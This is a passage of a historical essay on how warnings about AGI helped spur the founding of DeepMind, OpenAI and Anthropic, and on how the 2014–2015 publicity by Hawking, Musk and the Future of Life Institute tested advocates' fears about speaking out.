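Musk lost whatever influence he had when Google bought DeepMind. At his birthday party in July 2015 he argued about AI with Larry Page, Google's chief executive, who looked forward to digital minds and called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who ran a programme for new technology companies, and several researchers. They founded OpenAI at the end of the year.

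Emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Altman had already suggested something similar. On 25 May 2015 he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he feared what would happen if it won. In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create.

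Musk was a wealthy patron, so the people writing to him in these emails had reason to stress what worried him. The emails still suggest how one AGI project led to another. Musk and Altman both believed that AGI could be decisive, and they wanted a second developer because they distrusted the first.

In December 2022 Yudkowsky publicly criticised companies like OpenAI. On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the same post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman said that Yudkowsky got him and many others interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

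Altman was needling a critic, and "more than anyone else" is hard to believe because Yudkowsky never built a large AI system. But Altman's statement about DeepMind matches what reporters found independently. His statement about OpenAI is firsthand, although he had not named Yudkowsky as the reason in his email to Musk. Transformer attributes part of the motivation to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Altman had recommended on his blog in early 2015.

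### Anthropic and the safety researchers

Former OpenAI employees founded the next major company. Dario Amodei, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, led the work on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Metz and colleagues report that he thought OpenAI's $1 billion deal with Microsoft was making it too commercial. He and others tried to persuade the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. About 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021, intending to build AI under much tighter controls.

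Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, and Bankman-Fried's FTX supplied most of the second. Tallinn said in 2023 that he was glad to have a company focused on safety but that it was also a form of proliferation. Within three years of its founding, Anthropic had accepted investments from Amazon and Google worth up to $6 billion and was competing with OpenAI, which its founders had left.

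Richard Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that researchers who had entered the field to make AI safe did a great deal to make it more capable. Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, so he knew many of the people involved, though some of his account relies on memory and on what colleagues told him.

Ngo describes how Amodei justified larger language models partly on safety grounds. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. His team then used 10,000 specialised chips to train GPT-3. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

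Training models on people's judgements, the method that Paul Christiano and his colleagues published in 2017, had a similar history. In 2022, OpenAI used it to make a language model better at following instructions. People preferred the outputs of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of one more than a hundred times as large that had been trained only on examples. Several researchers on another project, which let a model look things up online, hoped it would make models more honest. Ngo reported that a researcher on the team described ChatGPT as that project without the web browsing.

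Christiano disputes how much this mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good examples of dialogue. Ngo answers that the comparison between the large and small models makes this hard to believe. The comparison shows that people liked the method's results, but not how many of ChatGPT's users would have stayed away from a slightly worse chatbot.

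Some researchers defended faster progress by arguing that it would prevent an "overhang", meaning a store of unused resources that could make later progress dangerously sudden. If companies ignored language models for five years while computers improved, AI's abilities might leap ahead once someone took an interest, before anybody could adjust. On this view, it is safer to use up the easy improvements early. Ngo objects that people applied the argument to whichever part of AI development they wanted to work on, and assumed that something else would slow progress later. If safety researchers help to speed up investment, algorithms and public interest, very little remains that could slow it.

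He also criticizes the common excuse that somebody else would have done the same work. Often that other person was also a researcher who worried about safety and was using the same excuse. If people at OpenAI and Anthropic each hurry because they expect the other company to, both groups can be right about the other and still make things worse.

However, Anthropic's experience with its first chatbot gives the excuse some support. The company had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. A race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

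### What would have happened anyway

Technology companies would have had strong reasons to pursue AI even if nobody had warned them about it. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students published a paper on a neural network that recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton then held an auction, in which Google, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid. DeepMind soon dropped out, Microsoft withdrew twice, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

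The bidders wanted better products and scarce researchers, and the Singularity Institute played no part in those events. By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook were also trying to buy DeepMind, and Google eventually offered $650 million. Without Thiel's money, DeepMind might have started later or not at all, but these companies would still have hired many of the same scientists.

AGI believers contributed a willingness to make very large bets on an unproven method. In 2022, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Altman and Brockman that he doubted large language models could work, and would keep doubting until one could do something that needed critical thinking, such as passing an advanced school biology test. OpenAI's team returned in August with GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. A company run by sceptics might have waited for the result before paying for the model.

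But believing in AGI did not guarantee good judgement about methods. According to the Less Wrong review of Mallaby's biography, DeepMind, whose founders had believed in AGI from the start, underestimated around 2019 how much models would improve with size, and fell behind for a while. Google had less interest in AGI but invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. It demonstrated its own chatbots in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, but did not release them widely. Somebody would therefore probably have built a system like ChatGPT within a few years of 2022 anyway.

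If the warnings brought powerful AI forward by even three years, they also removed three years of possible safety research. But the same warnings drew most safety researchers into the field. Whether the early strategists did more harm than good depends on how much they sped up safety research relative to AI development, and nobody knows how fast either would have gone without them.

Ngo does not confidently claim that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he says he cannot reliably reason about consequences on that scale. He complains that people who set out to advance safety faster than capability did the opposite. A reply on Less Wrong, *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, suggests that remedies such as holding leaders to account might only hide the community's lack of real power. The community probably did lack power over the industry as a whole after 2012, but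 in 2010, when DeepMind was looking for money, one introduction could make a difference.

By 2022 the companies were doing far more than their critics to attract competitors. On 1 October that year, Altman told OpenAI's board by email that one course of action "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded" (disclosed in *Musk v. Altman* and quoted by Willison). He was evidently thinking about how to discourage rivals. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and investors put billions of dollars into new rivals.

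### Who heard the warnings

Most of the contacts that led to the three companies were private or took place at events for people who already cared about technology. Few people in the founding stories started a company after reading an alarming newspaper article.

| Company | Private contacts | Public or published material |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel | The Singularity Summit |
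| OpenAI (2015) | Hassabis's lunch with Musk, Musk's argument with Page, dinner with Altman | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Musk's own warnings |
| Anthropic (2021) | Disagreements among colleagues at OpenAI, investors who worried about AI | Little evidence of any |

The table probably makes private contacts look somewhat more important than they were, because people remember a dinner with a billionaire better than an article they read, and journalists prefer to write about the dinner. Bostrom's book was a public influence, and Altman might never have become interested without some published argument. Even so, a book of several hundred pages is more like the institute's long essays than like a press campaign.

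A small audience could be more dangerous than a large one. Suppose a magazine article reaches a million readers, ten of whom have the money or skill to start an AGI company, and each of those ten has a 1% chance of acting on it. The article produces 0.1 new builders on average. Now suppose a private dinner has 20 guests, five of whom have the money or skill, and a long conversation has a 10% chance of persuading each of those five. The dinner produces 0.5 new builders on average, five times as many as the article, from an audience 50,000 times smaller. These figures are invented, but the institute did look for rich and technically gifted listeners, and it did prefer long conversations.

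Quiet work therefore did not avoid the attention hazard, and may have concentrated it. The qualities that made a listener useful to the Singularity Institute also made him capable of starting a competitor. The institute had itself begun as a plan to build AGI, so a visitor could reasonably conclude that people concerned about AGI responded by building it. A public audience would have included more potential builders, but also far more people who did not want to build AGI and might have objected to anyone else doing so.

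Private contact did give concerned people a chance to influence the builders. DeepMind's founders refused to sell unless the buyer agreed to bar military use of their technology and let an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered more money but rejected the terms. Google accepted them, and the ethics board held its first meeting in August 2015 at SpaceX, with Musk present. But Google owned the company, and within months Musk left to help found a competitor.

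Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer, compared the result to an oil industry in which people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three biggest companies. He meant the outcome to sound absurd, and it does. The comparison is a little unfair, because oil was already profitable and needed no environmentalists to promote it. In 2010 AGI had hardly any backers apart from people worried about its risks, which makes the attention hazard look worse than the comparison suggests.

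### When governments pay attention

Governments can spend more than any investor, so drawing their attention to AGI might cause an even larger race. Some people who work on AI policy argue that the danger is greatest when officials have a moderate understanding.

Officials who hardly think about AGI may still slow AI down because of ordinary concerns about jobs, children or fake videos. As they learn more, they may see AGI as a source of decisive military and economic power, treat a rival country as the main threat, and urge their own companies to go faster. Only officials who also understand that their own country might lose control of AGI have a strong reason to seek a treaty or halt development at home. On this argument, a campaign that convinces a government of AGI's power but not of the risk of losing control does more harm than one that fails completely.

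*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, illustrates the middle position. He took the risk of catastrophe seriously but still urged the United States to stay ahead of China. An older example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control. Both superpowers knew how dangerous nuclear weapons were, but neither trusted the other enough to agree.

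The advocate's choice comes down to the chance of getting officials past the middle. Let L, M and H be the chances that humanity avoids disaster when official awareness is low, moderate or high, with M the lowest. If a campaign has a probability q of producing high awareness and otherwise stops at moderate, it is worthwhile only when

q > (L − M) / (H − M).

With chances of 50, 30 and 80 per cent, the campaign is worth running only if its chance of full success is above 40 per cent. That would have been a good reason for a few unknown researchers not to approach governments in 2005.

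The calculation assumes that officials would have stayed ignorant without a campaign. If there was a 75 per cent chance that they would reach moderate awareness anyway, the 50 per cent in the example falls to 35, and a campaign needs only a 10 per cent chance of success. Companies have strong reasons to tell governments how powerful AI will be, and less reason to explain how it could escape their control. If researchers stay silent, officials hear only about AI's power, which encourages a race.

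A deeper objection is that "awareness" combines several beliefs, and one can spread without the others. An official can think that AGI is near without thinking that it will give anyone decisive power, or can fear AI itself before thinking much about China. Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 largely because of concern about extreme risks, without first joining an all-out race. In July 2025 the White House published an action plan with "Winning the Race" in its title, yet by the end of 2026 members of Congress were proposing to let the government block dangerous models. American officials seem to have moved toward both racing and regulation at the same time.

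Full understanding does not reliably produce restraint either. In October 1949 a committee of leading nuclear scientists, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised the American government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead because he expected the Soviet Union to build one anyway. Bostrom used the hydrogen bomb to argue that restraint can serve a country's own interests. A country that is already well ahead may lose by inventing the next weapon early, since its discoveries leak and its rivals catch up at a more destructive level. A selfish government would have this reason to slow down only if it were confident of its lead. The United States and the Soviet Union did limit missile defences by treaty in 1972, when each could already destroy the other.

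The strategists also had less control over officials' attention than the argument implies. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, while 200 million people watched online. Most researchers had expected this to take another ten years. Many people in China, where Go is very popular, took the match as a sign that their country was behind, and in July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. China would surely have invested in AI at some point, and Baidu had bid for Hinton's team five years earlier. But AlphaGo helped to alert Chinese officials, and Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind to its first investor.

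## The publicity of 2014 and 2015 as a first test

Until 2014, the evidence for the five fears came from small episodes, such as an unsuccessful pamphlet and a few days of jokes about a centre in Cambridge. Between May 2014 and January 2016, some of the most famous people in science and technology warned the public about AI, and news organisations around the world repeated their warnings. This publicity made it possible to compare the strategists' predictions with what happened.

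### The warnings

In May 2014, The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek. It used the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, starring Johnny Depp and then in cinemas, to get readers' attention. The four scientists wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that this might be "our worst mistake in history". They argued that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just promise to leave the lights on, yet humanity was doing roughly that about AI. They could name only four non-profit institutes that did serious research on the subject, including MIRI and FHI.

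They ended by telling everyone to consider how to improve the chances of a good outcome. They did not ask for a law, and their appeal gave ordinary readers little to do.

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that summer. By October it was a bestseller, and Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* listed favourable reviews in the *Guardian*, the *Economist* and the *Financial Times*. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) said the book had an "outsized" effect on the debate, which some people would call fear-mongering.

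On 24 October 2014 Musk took questions at an aerospace conference at MIT. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that, in answer to an audience member, he guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat". He said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes him going on to compare AI developers to the man in a story who summons a demon, sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it.

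Hawking gave his own warning on 2 December. The BBC had asked him about the new system he used to speak, which contained a simple form of AI. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared the warning to the *Terminator* films in its second sentence.

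Both men were answering questions, so the most famous warnings of the period were not part of a campaign. MIRI, the oldest organisation in the field, was reducing its outreach. Its plan for 2014, which Slate Star Codex quotes, was to leave most outreach to FHI, CSER, Russell and the new Future of Life Institute, and to concentrate on mathematics. MIRI had heard that AI researchers were beginning to ask what they and their students could do about the problem, and it wanted to have an answer.

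A critic in the same discussion, who had a doctorate in physics and worked in machine learning, thought the publicity was irrelevant. The critic argued that even if every famous cosmologist in the world wrote about AI risk, their writing would be worthless if AI researchers ignored it.

### A conference without reporters

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation that Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded in 2014, set out to interest those researchers directly. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which Tallinn helped to pay for. The group photograph on the institute's page, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), shows about 80 people, including Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, DeepMind's three founders, Google's general counsel, and Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2003 about regulation.

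The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or remarks without permission. The Less Wrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* notes that they did not make the conference public until it was over. These rules gave the guests some protection from ridicule and damage to their reputations. A professor could say she was worried without her words appearing beside a picture of a robot skull, and a sceptic could say what he thought without starting a public quarrel.

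The programme was also cautious. The economists spoke on the first afternoon. The possibility of losing control of AI came up on the second, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" with Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0*, as quoted by SuperSummary, that he wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working". By this he meant agreeing on research that people could start right away instead of arguing about how worried to be.

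The most productive event of these two years was therefore much closer to quiet work than to publicity. A small group held a private discussion for invited guests, as the Singularity Institute had always preferred to do, but the guests were far more prominent.

### A mild letter

The Future of Life Institute released an open letter on 11 January 2015. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), states that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and that researchers should study how to obtain its benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter's firmest sentence is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words "extinction", "danger" or "superintelligence".

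The signatories asked for more research and did not call for any restrictions. They attached a list of research topics, ranging from mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification to the legal liability for self-driving cars. The list included superintelligence, but it also cited an earlier panel of AI scientists who were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion and still thought more research would be valuable. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes this passage.

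Sceptics could sign such a letter, and several did, including Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni. Hinton, Bengio, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and MIRI's old critics Goertzel and Hibbard also signed it, as did Yudkowsky.

GiveWell said it did not know how far the letter's signatories saw themselves as supporting research on the loss of control over advanced AI. If they did support it, GiveWell thought, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the problem were neglecting it, which GiveWell also counted as a reason for concern. The second half of the argument is weak, because someone who has considered the problem for years and dismissed it may still sign a friendly letter in favour of useful research.

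The number of signatures grew quickly. When *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its editor counted nearly 7,000, many from fellows of the main American association of AI researchers. The total eventually reached 11,251. The first 70 names are better evidence of what experts thought, because the organisers knew those people's work.

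The organisers spoke just as carefully outside the letter. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran a centre for the study of human extinction, but the explanation he wrote that February, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), discussed jobs, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons before human-level AI, which he said was at least decades away according to most experts. Tegmark said the Institute had avoided the name "Existential Risk Institute" because it wanted "to emphasize the positive" (*Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*, The Christian Science Monitor).

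That headline shows how little control careful wording gave them over the coverage. The letter's wording persuaded experts to sign it, but editors could still write about robots. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists 13 outlets that covered the letter, including the BBC, CNBC and the *Telegraph*. Galef offered the list as a sample, and nobody seems to have made a full count.

### Musk's ten million dollars

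Four days after the letter came out, Musk promised the Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying that "all these leading AI researchers" were calling safety important, and that he agreed with them. The Institute later said that this widespread agreement had prompted the gift. But in *Life 3.0*, Tegmark calls the gift's announcement the climax of the conference. If so, Musk decided after a weekend with the researchers in private, before the public had seen the letter.

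Engadget's headline about Musk's donation to the Future of Life Institute said he was giving the money "to keep AI from going full Skynet". Researchers evidently did not mind, since about 300 applied for grants, requesting nearly $100 million in total. The Institute had planned to spend $6 million in the first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

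The Institute announced the results on 1 July 2015, the week that *Terminator Genisys* opened. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Tegmark said the problem with the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Some reporters passed this on. Fortune (2015) reported that Musk and the others were not worried about "the typical Hollywood fare involving terminators". Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* also includes Tegmark's correction, but its headline does not reflect it.

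The grants gave about $7 million to 37 teams. The largest, of $1.5 million, paid for a research centre that Bostrom led with colleagues at Cambridge. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received money to study how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Paul Christiano received money to study systems that do what a human operator would have done. But much of the money went to established AI researchers who had never worked for MIRI or FHI. Tom Dietterich, the president of the American association, studied how a program could detect a situation its designers had not foreseen. Manuela Veloso, a former president, worked on robots that explain their decisions.

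This was a lot of money for such a small field. MIRI's revenue in 2014 was $1.24 million, and FHI's budget for 2013 was about $1 million. The grants ran for up to three years, so they supplied around $2.3 million a year, about as much as the two organisations had between them.

Open Philanthropy thought the programme went well, but its officers found fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the Institute had led them to expect. Some leading researchers also withdrew between rounds, possibly because the grants were small for the effort of applying. This may be one reason the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all the powerful AI of the following decade. Open Philanthropy helped fund the programme, and the Institute's staff reviewed its account before publication, so the account is not fully independent. Its praise is easier to believe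 because it also published these complaints.

### AI researchers who feared for their funding

Several AI researchers at the association's annual conference in Austin, Texas, at the end of January 2015 thought Musk and Hawking were doing harm, according to CIO's *Scientists say AI fears unfounded, could hinder tech advances* (2015). Etzioni, who had signed the Institute's letter, said that taking some of the warnings literally "could set AI back." He thought it was appropriate to consider AI's long-term future, but worried that frightening remarks would slow research or reduce its funding. He complained that the line about a demon was meant to evoke emotion and did not start a discussion.

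The report itself quoted Musk on the demon but left out his sentence about regulatory oversight, so a reader would have learned of his fear but not of his fairly ordinary proposal.

The best-known objection came a month later from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and was now chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overpopulated in hundreds of years, after people had settled it, but nobody could do anything productive about that now. He said he was much more worried about jobs.

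The comparison depends on two claims, that the danger is very distant and that early work on it is useless. Ng based the first on translation programs, which had been trained on almost every text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than any person could read, and still translated worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI needed quite different methods. This was reasonable evidence in 2015, but the conclusion now looks wrong. The second claim does not follow from the first, because some problems take decades to solve. Russell and Tegmark (2015) argued in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that people should begin early for this reason.

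By December, Ng had softened a little. At a symposium at the main machine-learning conference, he compared the worry to planning for difficulties on a trip to Alpha Centauri, but he also said he was "actually glad" that other people were studying the ethics of AI. LeCun saw no reason why anyone would build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Shane Legg of DeepMind thought AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized" and wanted researchers to start preparing. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, concluded that few AI researchers had been worried about safety at the start of the year, and that many still weren't, but that most now accepted that someone should work on it and disagreed mainly about when. Conn wrote this for the Future of Life Institute about people who had come to a symposium on AI's effects on society, so her conclusion may not hold for the whole field.

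### The Luddite award

Every year, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave an award for the worst opposition to new technology. It was named after the Luddites, English workers who destroyed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) published ten nominations and invited the public to vote. One nomination went to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", and another to people who wanted to ban autonomous weapons. On 19 January, ITIF (2016) announced that the "alarmists" had won with 27 per cent of the vote.

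Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, said he did not think Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite. He called them pioneers and noted that Musk invested heavily in AI. But he complained that they had frightened the public and policymakers, which was "likely to erode support" for developing AI. He did not dismiss them as cranks, and his worry about the effect on investors implies that he thought people took their warnings seriously.

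Russell and Tegmark had answered him on Christmas Eve. If the word covered Musk, Bill Gates and Alan Turing, they wrote, it had "lost its meaning". They said they wanted to ensure that AI research could continue, since an accident that destroyed public confidence might slow it. They also pointed out that AI investment had reached a record since the debate began, and their best example was the billion dollars Musk and others had just pledged to OpenAI.

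That answer worked as a reply to Atkinson, but it would have alarmed anyone who feared drawing more people into building AGI. Russell and Tegmark presented OpenAI as a very large investment in beneficial AI, though it was also a new competitor in the race that the early strategists had wanted to prevent.

### How the five fears fared

| Fear | What it predicted | What would have shown it | What had happened by January 2016 |
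|---|---|---|---|
| Ridicule | Jokes about killer robots would make serious people dismiss the subject | Funders and experts staying away after mocking headlines | Many such headlines, but also $10 million from Musk and about 300 applicants for grants |
| A reputation as cranks | Respected scientists would avoid any association with the cause | Few expert signatures, or signatories withdrawing their names | More than 70 early signatories, then thousands, including leading sceptics, and a Luddite award |
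| The wrong recruits | Enthusiasts would crowd out careful researchers | A flood of poor applications, or a decline in the quality of research | 37 teams funded, many led by established academics, though fewer very strong proposals than Open Philanthropy expected |
| Early regulation | Frightened politicians would pass bad laws | Laws restricting AI research | None in the United States, Britain or the European Union |
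| More builders | Talk of AGI's power would attract new developers | New AGI projects whose founders cited the danger | OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges |

Four of the fears poorly predicted what followed the publicity of 2014 and 2015. The fifth, which the newspapers hardly mentioned, predicted it well, although the previous section found that OpenAI owed more to private conversations than to the press.

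The result for ridicule needs qualifying, because part of the fear was that people would take the warning seriously but misunderstand it. Ng said he saw no way for software to "turn evil", and that most people he talked to did not think AI was on the path to consciousness. At the Austin conference Lynne Parker, an official at America's National Science Foundation, said that robots becoming conscious and overcoming people was "really science fiction". Neither was answering Bostrom, whose argument did not depend on machines being conscious or evil. GiveWell looked for good arguments against worrying about AI and agreed with Russell that many critics had made this mistake. If leading experts believed the warning was about evil robots, the public probably did too. It is unclear whether films caused the confusion. Parker thought Hollywood had contributed to Americans' fear of robots, but Ng brought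 up consciousness himself and mentioned no film.

The Institute never had to deal with a crowd of recruits. It invited researchers to submit proposals, and experts rejected nearly nine out of ten. This suggests that an organisation can benefit from publicity without letting everybody in, provided it has money and reviewers, both of which the Singularity Institute lacked in 2005. Nobody counted how many people began working on AI safety during these years. The number of teams, 37, is a poor substitute because the teams included people already in the field, such as Bostrom, Christiano and Anna Salamon.

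The fear of regulation remained even though the publicity had gone well. In August 2015 GiveWell wrote that advocating regulation "would be premature", and Open Philanthropy listed counterproductive regulation among the risks of its grant. Both thought the research was more likely to reduce that risk than to increase it. GiveWell expected careful policy work to improve any rules that governments did adopt. It also thought politicians would see less need to intervene if computer scientists appeared to be dealing with the problem themselves. This second reason would not reassure someone who thought the public needed good laws.

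The Institute did ask for one restriction. Its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) describes a second open letter, signed by thousands of people, calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Diplomats were already discussing these weapons at the United Nations but had not agreed on a ban by the time of the Luddite award.

Atkinson and Etzioni had predicted that alarm would reduce investment in AI, while the strategists who worried about attracting builders had predicted the opposite. Total investment rose, so Atkinson and Etzioni were wrong about the direction, at least in the short run. Musk shows how both effects can occur in one person. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) reports that in the spring of 2015 he said people should put "vastly more effort" into AI safety than into advancing AI. That December, he helped start a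 company that did a great deal to advance it.

### Why the test was weak

Hawking and Musk were unusually hard to dismiss as cranks. Hawking was the world's most famous physicist, and Musk's companies had put electric cars on the road and rockets into orbit. If the Singularity Institute had gone to the newspapers in 2005, its spokesman would have been a 25-year-old without a degree. The good reception in 2015 is therefore weak evidence that the institute was wrong to fear for its reputation ten years earlier.

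Fame also caused a problem, because neither man was an AI researcher. Ng's interviewer described them as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that the media "relentlessly" covered Musk, Hawking and Gates, and directed readers to a list of AI researchers who were also worried. The Institute had spent months collecting experts' names, but journalists still preferred to cover the celebrities.

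The organisers had also designed their part of the publicity to avoid the feared harms. Their letter asked only for more research, so it gave politicians nothing to vote on and companies little reason to object. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how experts would have responded to a demand for a halt. The same institute first asked laboratories to pause in March 2023, when it called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. LeCun, who had signed the 2015 letter, refused to sign that one.

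No politician was yet winning or losing votes over AI risk, either, and there was little to gain by proposing a law about machines that most experts thought were decades away. Researchers' fears of regulation and party conflict were about a time when the public cared about the subject, and in 2015 it mostly did not. The official reports of October 2016 were calm, but by then only specialists had put much pressure on the people who wrote them.

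There was also no comparison case in which AI improved at the same rate without the publicity, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Deep learning was improving rapidly in these years, and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave this as the reason for the conference's timing. Better image and speech recognition would have made some researchers think about AI's dangers even if Hawking had never spoken to the BBC, and would have attracted investors even if everyone had kept quiet. The publicity may therefore deserve less credit for the grants and less blame for OpenAI than it seems to.

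Some harms also take much longer to appear than others, so 20 months without them means different things for different fears. Suppose that a person in May 2014 gave each fear an even chance of being right. If a fear is right, suppose also that the harm arrives at a random time, after an average delay of m months. The chance that a true fear would produce no harm in t months is then

s = e^(−t/m),

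and if nothing has happened by that time, the person should lower the probability of the fear from one half to s / (1 + s).

Ridicule works fast. If the average delay is six months, s is about 4 per cent, and 20 quiet months reduce the probability that the fear was right to about 3 per cent. Laws take longer, and with an average delay of six years, s is about 76 per cent and the probability falls only to 43 per cent. The delays are guesses, but the two results are so far apart that better guesses would probably not close the gap. By early 2016, someone who had feared ridicule in 2014 had good reason to reconsider, but someone who had feared bad laws had little reason to.

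The same delay makes it hard to judge the one fear that seemed to come true. When ITIF gave its award, OpenAI was less than six weeks old and had released no products. Its founders had promised to share their research widely, and many people, including Russell and Tegmark, thought it was good news for safety.

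## What staying quiet cost

The five fears are all about harm that speaking out might do. Staying quiet also did harm, but that harm was easier to overlook because it came from work that nobody did, such as training spokespeople and drafting treaties. People began to notice it in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when reporters and politicians suddenly wanted to know what governments should do about AI. Many of the people who had worried about AI longest had no answer ready.

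### The option few people discussed

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Grace (2022) asked why people who thought AI might kill everyone had hardly considered slowing it down. She caricatured them as planning to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, giving up after fifteen years, and still thinking it delusional to ask other people to stop building the dangerous kind. She wasn't sure that slowing AI was wise, but she thought people had dismissed the idea without examining it, and she suspected a "quasi-taboo".

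One common reason for dismissing a slowdown was that a careful developer who slowed down would lose a race to a careless one. Grace tested this with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs one unit. If only one of them builds it and the world survives, the builder takes ten units from the other. If anyone builds it, there is a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses ten units. On average, a player loses nothing if neither builds, one unit if only that player builds, six if both build, and ten if only the other builds.

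| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other to hold back have no reason to race. With these payoffs, racing is the best choice whatever the other does only if the chance of catastrophe is below 45 per cent. Grace made up the numbers and pointed out that extinction would be a loss far more than ten times the price of the research. If the loss were 1,000 units, the threshold would fall to slightly under 1 per cent. Each player also needs to know that the other sees the danger, and neither can learn this if everyone keeps quiet about it.

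Grace worried less than the early strategists about ignorant regulators. She argued that somebody who wants to slow a whole industry does not need to understand it, because clumsy rules usually slow things down anyway. This does not fully answer Yudkowsky's old worry that a ban would stop respectable laboratories and leave the work to reckless ones.

She also doubted that the public was hard to convince, because she could not remember having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist had ranted to her about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago had agreed with her enthusiastically. She guessed that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals who moved in the same circles as the people warning about AI. These are one researcher's anecdotes, but Muehlhauser had no better evidence for his gloomy guess about pamphlets.

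### Asking for a halt

The Future of Life Institute tested the public's reaction on 22 March 2023, when it published its letter calling for a six-month pause. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the request covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* that the institute would never have published the letter if it had listened to "what everybody was telling them in the community". She thought that advice was badly wrong because the public was ready to hear the message.

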